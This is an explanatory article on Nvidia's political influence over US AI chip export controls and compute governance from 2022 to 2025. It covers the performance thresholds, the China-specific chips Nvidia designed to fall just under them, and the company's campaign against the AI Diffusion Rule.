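# Nvidia's political influence on AI chip and compute policy

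## AI chips, export controls and the idea of governing AI through computing power

Nvidia is an American company that designs most of the chips that other companies use to train and run advanced artificial intelligence. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, founded it in California in 1993 with Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem to make graphics chips for computer games. ABC News, in *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), dates the company's turn to AI to 2012, when researchers at the University of Toronto used Nvidia chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what a photograph shows. Nvidia then moved its investment towards machine learning. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on Nvidia hardware on 30 November 2022.

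Less than two months before that launch, the US government had issued its first export controls on such chips, aimed at China. Export controls forbid sending listed goods to certain countries or buyers without a government licence. Since Nvidia designs most of these chips, US rules about AI chips apply mostly to its products.

### From design to data centre

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, repeats one simple operation an enormous number of times. It multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. A neural network consists mostly of large grids of numbers, and passing data through it means multiplying grids, which takes billions of these steps. Most of them can happen at the same time, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units finishes long before an ordinary processor, which has a few fast units and works through varied instructions a few at a time. Drawing images takes much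 the same arithmetic, so the chips Nvidia made for video games were already suited to AI. Nvidia still calls its accelerators graphics processing units (GPUs). The best known is the H100, which went on sale in late 2022. The H200 is the same processor with more memory, and the Blackwell generation followed from late 2024.

Nvidia designs its AI accelerators, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures the processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in the same package and supplies data fast enough to keep it running. Memory and packaging have both been in short supply, so the number of accelerators produced each year depends on their availability as well as on customers' orders.

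The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the B200, one of Nvidia's main Blackwell chips, costs about $6,400 to produce. Huang said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. At those margins, losing a market would cost Nvidia a lot of profit.

Few customers buy bare chips. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro build the chips into servers, and most Nvidia servers appear to reach customers this way, though Nvidia also sells complete systems. The usual Blackwell product is a rack of 72 GPUs that sells for around $3 million. Server assembly matters for export control because Nvidia's immediate customer is often an assembler, which then sells the machine to someone else.

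Cloud companies own most of the machines. Epoch AI calculates that the five largest, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (the "hyperscalers"), owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Next are the neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, of which CoreWeave is the biggest. Users mostly rent their computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the hardware their models run on. Renting allows a customer to use a chip that stays in another country, which lawyers and officials call remote access.

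Nvidia's data centre revenue was about $15 billion in all of fiscal year 2023. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, puts it at $107.6 billion for a single quarter, with $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from neoclouds, AI laboratories and other buyers. He notes that the hyperscalers are designing their own chips to replace Nvidia's.

### How much of the world's AI computing power is Nvidia's

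Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of total AI computing capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (November 2026). Epoch AI puts the share at "over 60%", with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. Nvidia's share of new capacity was a little higher, at 65.5% in the last quarter of 2025, about three times Google's, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*.

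These percentages are based on H100-equivalents. Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second, divides it by the H100's figure, and multiplies by the number of chips sold. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure uses a chip's theoretical maximum speed, which is a poor guide to its performance in practice. The count is based on vendors' recorded sales, so it includes chips still in a warehouse because they lack a server or a power connection. The standard figures exclude chips smuggled into China, which Epoch AI estimates separately.

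Nvidia looks more dominant when measured by revenue. The Chinese financial site 东方财富网, in *摩根大通分析师：英伟达AI算力合约份额从83%降至39%* (2026), reported an estimate by Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan Asset Management that Nvidia took 83% of AI chip revenue between 2023 and 2025. Price probably explains much of the gap. In Epoch AI's data, Google paid about $6,000 for a TPU v5p, which has a little under half the capacity of an H100, while the H100 sold for about $25,000. Google therefore paid roughly half as much per unit of computing power.

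Cembalest also reports, however, that Nvidia's GPUs make up only 39% of the future computing power that laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic have contracted to buy. The market research firm TrendForce (2026) expects servers with custom chips to rise from 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026 to nearly 40% by 2030. Nvidia has been dominant since 2022, but it may not remain so for long, at least among the biggest customers.

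### Who makes the rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It has several tools that work in different ways.

The most basic export control is a list of goods. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes a class of product by its technical properties, gives it a number (3A090 for advanced AI chips) and names the destinations for which an exporter needs a licence. BIS also announces how it will treat licence applications. An application will almost certainly fail under a "presumption of denial", whereas it may succeed under "case-by-case review". BIS can therefore open or close a market by switching between these policies, without changing any technical threshold.

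Another instrument is the Entity List, which names organisations instead of goods. An exporter needs a licence to send controlled US goods to anyone on it. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, has been on the list since 2019.

Export controls also include end-use rules, which apply when an exporter knows that an item will serve a user such as a foreign military intelligence service. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability of such a use, so a seller who ignores obvious warning signs can be liable. In July 2025 one exporter agreed to a $140 million penalty on that basis. The seller's state of mind does not matter when it ships listed goods, or ships to firms on the Entity List, without a license.

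Under the "foreign direct product" rules, the US government also claims authority over goods that companies make abroad with American technology. Without these rules, the export controls would not cover many AI chips, which are made in Taiwan and may never enter the United States.

BIS can put a rule into force first and take comments afterwards. In October 2023, it issued a rule with an effective date of 16 November and gave the public 60 days to respond. Companies and their trade bodies use these comment periods. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chipmakers, filed a letter on the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 measure that set worldwide licensing and country quotas for AI chips (SIA, 2025). Such letters can influence later rules. BIS (2023) said it changed the chip thresholds partly because of public comments on the earlier rule.

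A president can act much faster. In December 2025 Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. BIS then had to turn the announcement into regulation, which it did with a rule of 13 January 2026 that moved the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (Tang and Tran, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, 2026). An administration can also leave a rule in place without enforcing it. In May 2025 Trump's officials said they would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it was still in the federal code in February 2026, and Morgan Lewis warned clients that a later administration could start enforcing it.

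Congress is the slowest of these actors, but BIS and the president cannot undo its statutes alone. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export control authority to cloud services. Few bills of this kind become law by themselves, so their sponsors often try to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, because Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. A small number of senior members negotiate the final text and can drop a provision without a separate vote.

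A company that wants to change a rule can therefore lobby the officials who draft it, a president who can overrule them, and the handful of legislators who settle the NDAA's terms.

### The number that decides which chips need a licence

A control on "advanced" chips needs a definition of advanced. BIS uses a score called total processing performance (TPP), which the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as follows:

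TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the number of bits in each number being multiplied. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and multiplying by the bit length cancels most of that advantage. If a chip's score differs by bit length, the highest score counts.

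The H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure already includes the factor of 2, so the chip's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Its 8-bit peak is about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 gives nearly the same TPP. Nvidia's data sheets often advertise figures twice as high, which assume that the chip can skip many multiplications by zero ("sparsity"), but the rule excludes that assumption.

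The main threshold is 4,800, and the H100 scores more than three times that. If TPP were the only measure, buyers could easily get around the limit by wiring together many small chips that each fall below it. BIS therefore added a second measure in 2023, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100 has an area of about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.

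| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

An exception lets exporters ship lower-tier data centre chips if they notify BIS in advance and BIS does not object. The exception also covers gaming chips that score 4,800 or more, and the control does not apply to gaming chips with lower scores.

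TPP is useful because anyone can calculate it from a chip's data sheet. Its obvious weakness is that it leaves out the amount and speed of a chip's memory, both of which matter a great deal when running large models. Designers can also work right up to an exact numerical limit, and Nvidia went on to build chips for China that were just inside the limits.

### Compute governance

Export controls are the most developed form of compute governance, which means steering or overseeing AI development by controlling, or gathering information about, the computing hardware it needs ("compute" means computing power). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Girish Sastry and colleagues, 2024) sets out the idea. A government with some control over chips could use it in three ways. First, it could find out who owns large numbers of accelerators, and so who is in a position to build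 the most capable systems, before those systems are built. Second, it could influence who gets chips, for instance by denying them to a rival state or reserving some for university researchers. Third, it could enforce limits, for instance by withholding hardware from anyone who ignores a rule against training models above a certain size without safety tests. Keeping chips from China is only one use of these tools, which could in principle also support a domestic safety regime or an international agreement.

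Hardware is easier to govern than AI's other ingredients, data and software, partly because those are easy to copy. Once a trained model is on the internet, no government can recall it, and an algorithm can spread through a published paper or in someone's head. A chip is a physical object that only one party can hold at a time. Sastry and colleagues add that chips are easy to count and that large collections of them are hard to hide. An H100 draws 700 watts, and by Epoch AI's rule of thumb a data centre needs about twice the power of the chips inside it, so a 10-megawatt site could run roughly 7,000 of them. BIS has told exporters to scrutinise customers more closely above that size. Hardware is also easier to govern because very few companies can carry out certain steps in the supply chain. A single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits,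 TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, and Nvidia designs most of the accelerators. A regulator would therefore need the cooperation of only a few firms, whereas rules on software might have to reach millions of people.

The case for controlling chips is weaker for their use than for their possession. Tang and Tran call cloud rental "a path of least resistance" for buyers who cannot import the chips, and customers can split a large job across many small rentals to stay below any reporting threshold. But they note that cloud companies already meter their customers for billing and can cut off access at once, which nobody can do with an ordinary chip once it has shipped.

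Governing AI through computing power is attractive because the AI chip market is concentrated. But that concentration also means regulators would most need to work through Nvidia, which has a great deal of money at stake in the outcome. This raises the questions of how far Nvidia has shaped the rules that govern its own products, and whether its dominance makes governing AI this way more or less feasible.

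## 2022 to 2024: the first chip rules and the chips Nvidia designed to fit them

The first US restrictions on AI chips reached the companies before BIS published any general rule. In late August 2022, Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD said that the Commerce Department had put some of their chips under export control. One was Nvidia's A100, the data centre chip that preceded the H100 (Euronews, 2022). China had provided 26% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal year 2022 (TechNode, 2022), and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market* put the possible loss at $400 million in one quarter.

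BIS followed with a general rule on 7 October 2022. In its Federal Register notice, BIS said China was using advanced chips to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and run mass surveillance. BIS believed that restricting sales only to known military customers would not be enough, because the Chinese government was deliberately merging civilian and military research and exporters often could not tell what a product would be used for. It therefore controlled chips by their performance, whoever the Chinese buyer was.

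### Two conditions, and chips that met only one

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it both scored at least 4,800 on the measure that BIS later named TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Link speed matters mainly for training large models. Developers split that job among thousands of chips, which constantly pass intermediate results to one another, and slow links leave the chips idle.

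The A100 only just met both conditions. It performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. By early November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, whose links run at 400. The H800 was a version of the H100 with the same kind of cut, and Nvidia also reduced its 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific computing needs and AI mostly does not. In other respects the processors were basically identical to the originals, according to Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*

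An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The programming claim mattered because the rule covered any chip that had the forbidden link speed or was "programmable to have" it, so a limit that customers could remove in software would not have been enough. Nvidia declined to say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department.

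The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a chip with slow enough links could exceed the processing threshold. The H800 kept the H100's processing score, more than three times the threshold, and Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence. The slower links did hinder Chinese developers, but good engineers could apparently recover much of the lost performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reportedly used a few thousand H800s, changed the way it divided work between chips to compensate.

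### The October 2023 revision

BIS took a year to revise the rule. It received 43 relevant public comments, and several commenters complained that it was unclear exactly what counted as an "operation". According to its Federal Register notice, BIS also worked closely on the new definition of TPP with its technical advisory committees, through which the industry advises it. The industry therefore helped write the measure that would limit its own products, which was probably unavoidable because the definition is so technical.

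BIS released the new rule on 17 October 2023. It wrote that it had learned that chips outside the 2022 control could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It did not name the A800 and H800 in that passage, but both fit the description, and the new thresholds covered them. BIS also dropped the link-speed test, so a high enough TPP now triggered the licence requirement by itself. In one reply to a commenter in the notice, BIS wrote that it "retains this parameter", but the new legal text contains no such test, and National Law Review reported that BIS had removed it.

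The rule's other new test, performance density, blocked Nvidia's L4, which has modest computing power but a high density because the chip is small. This surprised SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, because the L4 was well below the performance level that even supporters of strict controls wanted to restrict.

### The H20 against the 2023 thresholds

About three weeks later, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie 2023) reported that Nvidia already had samples of three new chips for China, the most powerful of which was the H20. It described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line", and the published specifications support that description.

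TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* gives the H20's peak speed as 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 148 trillion 16-bit operations. The TPP is the same at either length:

296 × 8 = 2,368

148 × 16 = 2,368

If the H20 has the same area as the H200, another chip of the Hopper generation, which EvoKernel Specs' *NVIDIA H200 SXM 141GB* lists at 814 square millimetres, its performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.91. It then escapes all four tests:

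| A chip is controlled if it has | H20 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP 2,368 | Not controlled |
| TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more | Density 2.91 | Not controlled |
| TPP of 2,400 to just under 4,800 and density of 1.6 to just under 5.92 | TPP 2,368 | Not controlled, by 32 points of TPP |
| TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Density 2.91 | Not controlled, by 0.29 |

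The TPP limit of 2,400 constrained the design before the density limit did, since a processor of that size would not reach a density of 3.2 until its TPP was about 2,600. Nvidia could have gone higher and used the lower tier's exception, but by staying just below the tier it avoided even having to notify BIS and wait 25 days.

The density formula also made compliance easier for Nvidia. It divides performance by the area of the whole processor, so a designer can lower a chip's density by disabling arithmetic units and leaving the silicon in place. A large chip with most of its arithmetic units disabled passes even though the small L4 fails.

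### What the H20 gave up and what it kept

arthurchiao.art's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* sets the H20's specifications beside the H100's, and NVIDIA gives the same link speed for the H100.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 989 trillion | 148 trillion |
| TPP | about 15,800 | 2,368 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB per second | 4.0 TB per second |
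| Link speed | 900 GB per second | 900 GB per second |

Nvidia cut the chip's peak arithmetic performance to 85% below the H100's. It restored the full link speed, which BIS no longer limited, and gave the chip more and faster memory than the H100 had. BIS had never limited memory capacity or speed.

Fast memory matters because a language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, doing very little arithmetic with each. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) explains that the standard way to find the bottleneck is to divide a chip's peak arithmetic rate by its memory bandwidth. If a job needs fewer operations per byte than that ratio, memory bandwidth limits its speed and some of the arithmetic units sit idle. With 8-bit numbers, the ratio is about 590 operations per byte for the H100 and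 74 for the H20. Generating text for a single user takes only a few operations per byte, so nearly all the arithmetic capacity of either chip goes unused.

If a model's parameters fill 70 gigabytes, the H100 can read them about 48 times per second, so it can write at most 48 tokens per second for one user. The H20 can read them 57 times per second, or 19% more, which is close to the "over 20%" advantage in running language models that Patel and colleagues gave for the H20.

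The H20 does worse at other jobs. Operators usually serve many users at once, so each reading of the parameters serves the whole group. As the group grows, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit long before the H100 does. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, however, cites measurements that suggest memory remains the bottleneck on GPUs even with large groups. Reading a long prompt and training a model both require a lot of arithmetic. Based on peak figures, a developer would need nearly seven H20s to replace one H100 in training.

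Chinese developers trained on H20s anyway. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) points to Hunyuan-Large, a language model Tencent trained on them, and argues that limits on hardware performance are futile because better software can make up the difference. The paper puts the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, which is hard to reconcile with its peak performance, 15% of the H100's. Tencent's model is good evidence that a large company can train on H20s, but not that the limits had no effect. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300, Nvidia's top chip of 2025, offers about five times as much processing per dollar as the H20. A rule that makes training several times more expensive slows rivals down even if it doesn't stop them.

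### Raimondo's warning

Gina Raimondo, Commerce Secretary under President Joe Biden, warned chip companies about the redesigns at a defence conference in California on 2 December 2023. If a company redesigned a chip around a "cut line" in a way that let China do AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day" (Fox Business, *Commerce secretary to crack down on Nvidia AI chips*). She wanted companies to work towards the government's security goal, not just stay under a numerical limit (Fierce Sensors, *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China*). She said chip executives in the audience had been "a little cranky" about lost revenue (Fortune, 2023). She also complained that her budget was $200 million, which she compared to the cost of a few fighter jets.

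Huang responded that Nvidia's chips for China would comply with the export rules, and later that month Raimondo described talks with the company in friendly terms. "They want to do the right thing," she said, according to ExecutiveGov's *Gina Raimondo on Permissible Sale of Nvidia's AI Chips to China*, adding that Nvidia obviously wanted to sell as many chips as possible. She said Nvidia could sell China AI chips for commercial uses, but not the most powerful ones, which would allow China to train frontier models.

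Nvidia's comments on its China chips in these years addressed only whether the products were legal. They were far milder than Huang's attacks on the controls from 2025 onwards, and Nvidia had little reason to start a dispute then. Raimondo did not carry out her threat against the H20. The chip reached the Chinese market in 2024 as the replacement for the H800, as Tom's Hardware reported in *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around U.S. export bans*. It remained legal until the Trump administration halted sales for a few months in 2025.

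### Compliance, or the defeat of the rule's purpose

Much of the press wrote that Nvidia had skirted or circumvented the rules. The industry analyst Patrick Moorhead objected to that description in November 2023, according to Wccftech, and his legal case was strong. A published threshold defines what a company may sell, and each of these chips was under the threshold in force when Nvidia designed it. BIS recognised this too. When a commenter suggested that good corporate compliance programmes made further controls unnecessary, BIS replied in the Federal Register that such programmes "are designed to follow the rules as they are written".

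The A800 and H800 complied with the rule but defeated its purpose, since BIS found that their training capability was "nearly comparable" to that of the restricted chips.

The H20 is a harder case. BIS presented the 2023 thresholds as a control on chips for training AI, and by that standard they achieved a good deal: the TPP of the best chip Nvidia could sell in China without a licence fell from about 15,800 to 2,368. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that the revised definition covered the relevant chips, and that widespread smuggling then replaced legal workarounds. Buyers would have had little reason to smuggle if the H20 had been a full substitute. But BIS also wrote that China wanted advanced chips for the "development and deployment" of AI models with military uses. The H20 was often as good for deployment as the chip it replaced,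 and sometimes better.

### Writing thresholds when one company designs most of the chips

In 2022 a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both of two limits, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by cutting whichever quality mattered less to its customers. The 2023 rule had several separate tests, and meeting any one of them was enough to require a licence.

Rule-writers also learned that chip designers will improve whatever aspects of performance the rules don't measure. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) searched systematically through chip designs that comply with the rules and found that the best were 27% faster than a restricted chip at generating text and 4% faster at processing prompts. They recommend combining the processing score with limits on a chip's architecture. In their tests, chips with similar scores on such a combined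 measure varied up to 42 times less in actual performance than chips with similar theoretical processing power. BIS began to control high-bandwidth memory in 2024, but that control does not cover memory already packaged with a processor, so it would not have covered the H20.

Nvidia's dominance made these problems worse, because it earned enough in China to design chips to fit the threshold. If dozens of firms designed AI chips, few would earn enough there to justify a special product, and a threshold would only divide existing chips into allowed and restricted ones. BIS took a year to revise its rule, and Nvidia had H20 samples within weeks of the revision.

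Nvidia's dominance also helped BIS, which had only one company's catalogue to watch. In August 2022 it restricted the A100 by dealing directly with Nvidia. This is much faster than rewriting a threshold and harder to design around, because the company cannot know in advance which chips BIS will restrict. But such decisions depend on the judgement of whoever holds office, which makes access to those officials much more valuable to Nvidia.

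## January to May 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule and Nvidia's campaign against it

At the end of 2024, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to China and certain other countries, but not to most of the world. A trader in a country where no licence was needed could import H100s legally and then smuggle them to China. On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued a rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, that extended the licence requirement to every country. "Diffusion" here means the spread of a technology.

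Exporters had until 15 May to comply, so Donald Trump, who took office on 20 January, had to decide whether to enforce the rule.

### Allies, embargoed countries and everyone else

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) gave the best terms to the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. A company based and operating in these places could import chips without a licence if it signed a one-time certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to companies from outside the list or rent them out to train those companies' most advanced models.

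China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo faced a presumption of denial, as China already did.

All other countries fell into a middle group with quotas, which included close partners such as Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel (Fortune, 2025). Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the allied list, so the rule treated companies within the EU's single market differently. The restrictions depended on a company's headquarters as well as its location, so a Swiss company could not escape them by putting its data centre in Germany.

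### The quotas in chips

BIS would normally approve licences for a middle-group country until the total reached 790 million TPP, and refuse them after that. This is roughly 50,000 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each, which would draw 35 megawatts, or about 70 with the rest of the data centre. The limit covered 2025 to 2027 as a whole and excluded chips delivered before 2025. A government could get its country's quota raised by up to 100% by giving Washington security assurances.

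Small buyers did not need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) lets each buyer outside the embargoed group receive 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s. A university or hospital would rarely need more. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, an official notice to exporters, describes the limit as far below the amount needed to train the most advanced models.

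The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a buyer could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. But buyers certified their own totals, so a smuggler could set up ten shell companies with no visible common owner and order 17,000 chips through them. Exporters had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, which would have given it some warning.

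A large buyer could apply to become a "validated end user", which meant that BIS had vetted it in advance and it no longer needed a licence for each shipment. The status came in two forms.

National status let a company from almost anywhere outside the embargoed group install chips in one country, up to a fixed limit for each company. A company from the middle group also needed an agreement between its government and the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that chips sent to validated companies did not use up the host country's quota. A country with several validated companies could therefore have had many times the computing power of the 50,000 H100s its quota allowed.

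| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | about 50,000 |
| One country with government assurances | up to 1.58 billion | about 100,000 |
| One validated company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One validated company in one country, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 |

The company limits rose eightfold while the country quota stayed the same, so BIS evidently wanted growth to come from companies it had vetted. Every step in the company schedule is exactly 15,825 multiplied by a round number (40,000, 60,000, 80,000 and so on), and 15,825 is within a few points of the TPP of Nvidia's H100. BIS therefore seems to have chosen the limits as numbers of H100s and then converted them to TPP.

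Universal status was for companies from the United States and the 18 allies. One approval let them build in any country outside the embargoed group. They could put no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the allied list, and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States. An American cloud company with a million H100s could have placed up to 250,000 across all middle-group countries, including up to 70,000 in Poland. To go beyond that, it would first have had to build more in the United States or an allied country.

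### What a validated data centre had to do

Validated companies had to meet FedRAMP High, the security standard for cloud services that hold the US government's most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year. Server areas could not have windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless the site had an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The companies also needed defences against tampering with the chips and a plan to prevent the chips from being seized. Twice a year they had to report to BIS how many chips they had and where.

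Applicants for national status also had to explain how they would show that the chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long a signal takes to travel to nearby secure servers and back. This was an early official version of the location verification that Congress later debated.

One condition would have helped Nvidia. A validated company had to show that it did not depend on advanced AI chips from China or other embargoed countries. The largest foreign data centres would therefore have had to choose between American chips and Huawei's.

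### The control on model weights

A country without enough chips to train an advanced model could still get one by copying its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. The rule therefore required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models, with a presumption of denial for recipients based outside the allied list. It also covered models that companies trained abroad on US-controlled chips.

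BIS exempted published weights, since anyone can already download them. It also exempted any model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best published model. As published models improved, this threshold would rise and the control would cover fewer unpublished models. A company in the middle group could still use an American model over the internet, because the rule did not restrict ordinary paid access.

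### The case for the rule

The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) states that advanced models could help their users develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and run mass surveillance. It also states that AI could bring large economic and social benefits if vetted companies ran it securely.

The rule had two practical aims. One was to stop diversion, the movement of a lawfully exported chip to a forbidden buyer. If only some countries are covered by a licence requirement, smugglers can route chips through the others. A worldwide requirement would let BIS see nearly every large order, and the quotas would limit how many chips could leak through any one country. The second aim, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, was to keep most AI data centres in the United States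 and allied countries. That aim explains the percentage limits on cloud companies, which would make little sense as a measure against smuggling because companies such as Microsoft were unlikely to smuggle chips out of their own data centres.

Raimondo said the policy would protect national security while "ensuring controls do not stifle innovation or U.S. technological leadership", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*. BIS also argued that a three-year schedule would let the industry plan.

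The case for preventing diversion was strong, and the Trump administration later accepted much of it. Keeping data centres at home was harder to justify because it required the United States to limit chip exports to friendly countries with no known record of diversion. Those countries might reasonably have started looking for other suppliers.

### Nvidia's case

Nvidia published a response by Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs. Finkle called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and said it would slow innovation worldwide and squander America's technological lead. He described it as a "200+ page regulatory morass" that officials had drafted in secret and without proper legislative review. He wrote that the government was trying to "rig market outcomes". He also said the rule would do nothing for US security and would cover technology already common in gaming PCs.

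Some of Nvidia's criticism was fair. BIS wrote the rule without publishing a draft for comment, and the rule did limit how much computing power private companies could sell to whole countries. The complaint about Congress was weaker, since Congress had given the executive branch the power to control exports in 2018. The gaming claim was misleading, because one of the rule's exceptions let exporters send chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres to any country outside the embargoed group without a licence. The claim that the rule would do nothing for security was also implausible, since it would have closed legal routes that smugglers could use.

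Nvidia's best argument was that if the United States limited what Brazil or Poland could buy, they might turn to another supplier, whose products would then improve with the extra customers and revenue. John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, similarly said the rule would cede ground abroad (Fortune, 2025). This argument depends on whether another supplier has enough good chips to sell. It also applies better to the country quotas than to validated companies, which had to avoid Chinese AI chips anyway.

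Nvidia had a lot of money at stake. Fortune noted that it earned more from sales abroad than at home.

In the statement, Finkle also credited the first Trump administration with laying the foundation for America's success in AI, and closed by looking forward to "a return to policies that strengthen American leadership". With a week left of Biden's term, Nvidia was clearly addressing the incoming administration, which would decide whether to enforce the rule.

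### The campaign from January to May

Nvidia began its campaign before BIS released the rule. According to Fortune, citing the New York Times, it lobbied the Biden administration alongside Microsoft and Oracle, without success. While the rule was still pending, HotHardware's *NVIDIA Is Furious Over Biden Admin's Sweeping Tech Export Restrictions* reported that Finkle had told journalists and analysts it made "no sense" for the White House to control everyday data centre technology. On 13 January he published his longer attack on the rule.

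Nvidia then took its campaign to the new administration. BIS accepted written comments on the rule until 15 May. The Semiconductor Industry Association filed a letter, and Anthropic filed in support of the rule. At the end of April, Huang told reporters in Washington that the administration should revise the policy so that American AI technology could spread faster.

Foreign governments objected too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from "industry and U.S. partners and allies" in the months before BIS dropped the rule. The governments objected because quotas affected their cloud companies and because being left off the list of allies implied that Washington did not fully trust them.

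On 13 May, two days before exporters had to comply and before the comment period had closed, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said that the requirements would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". It promised a replacement but gave no date. A week later, in Taipei, Huang said that the rule's basic assumptions had been wrong.

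BIS issued three pieces of guidance on the same day. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists them:

- A warning about advanced Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend line. It relied on General Prohibition 10, which forbids dealing in goods when a person knows that someone has broken US export rules in making or moving them.
- A policy statement on the use of US chips to train AI models for Chinese companies.
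- Advice to companies on how to detect and prevent diversion.

The guidance on diversion and training dealt with the same problem as the abandoned rule, but left exporters to judge their own customers. Nvidia avoided the rule's quotas. The Huawei warning also helped Nvidia commercially, because it made buying from its main Chinese rival legally risky even outside China.

### Unenforced for eighteen months, then formally removed

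The May announcement did not repeal the rule. An agency normally has to publish a new regulation to remove an existing one, and BIS did not do so for a year and a half. One version of the press release said BIS had "announced" a rescission, and another said it had "initiated" one.

Exporters faced unclear AI chip controls. Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce Department official, told an advisory committee in June 2025 that she would advise companies to follow the rules as published. "Either fix it or don't," she said, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025).

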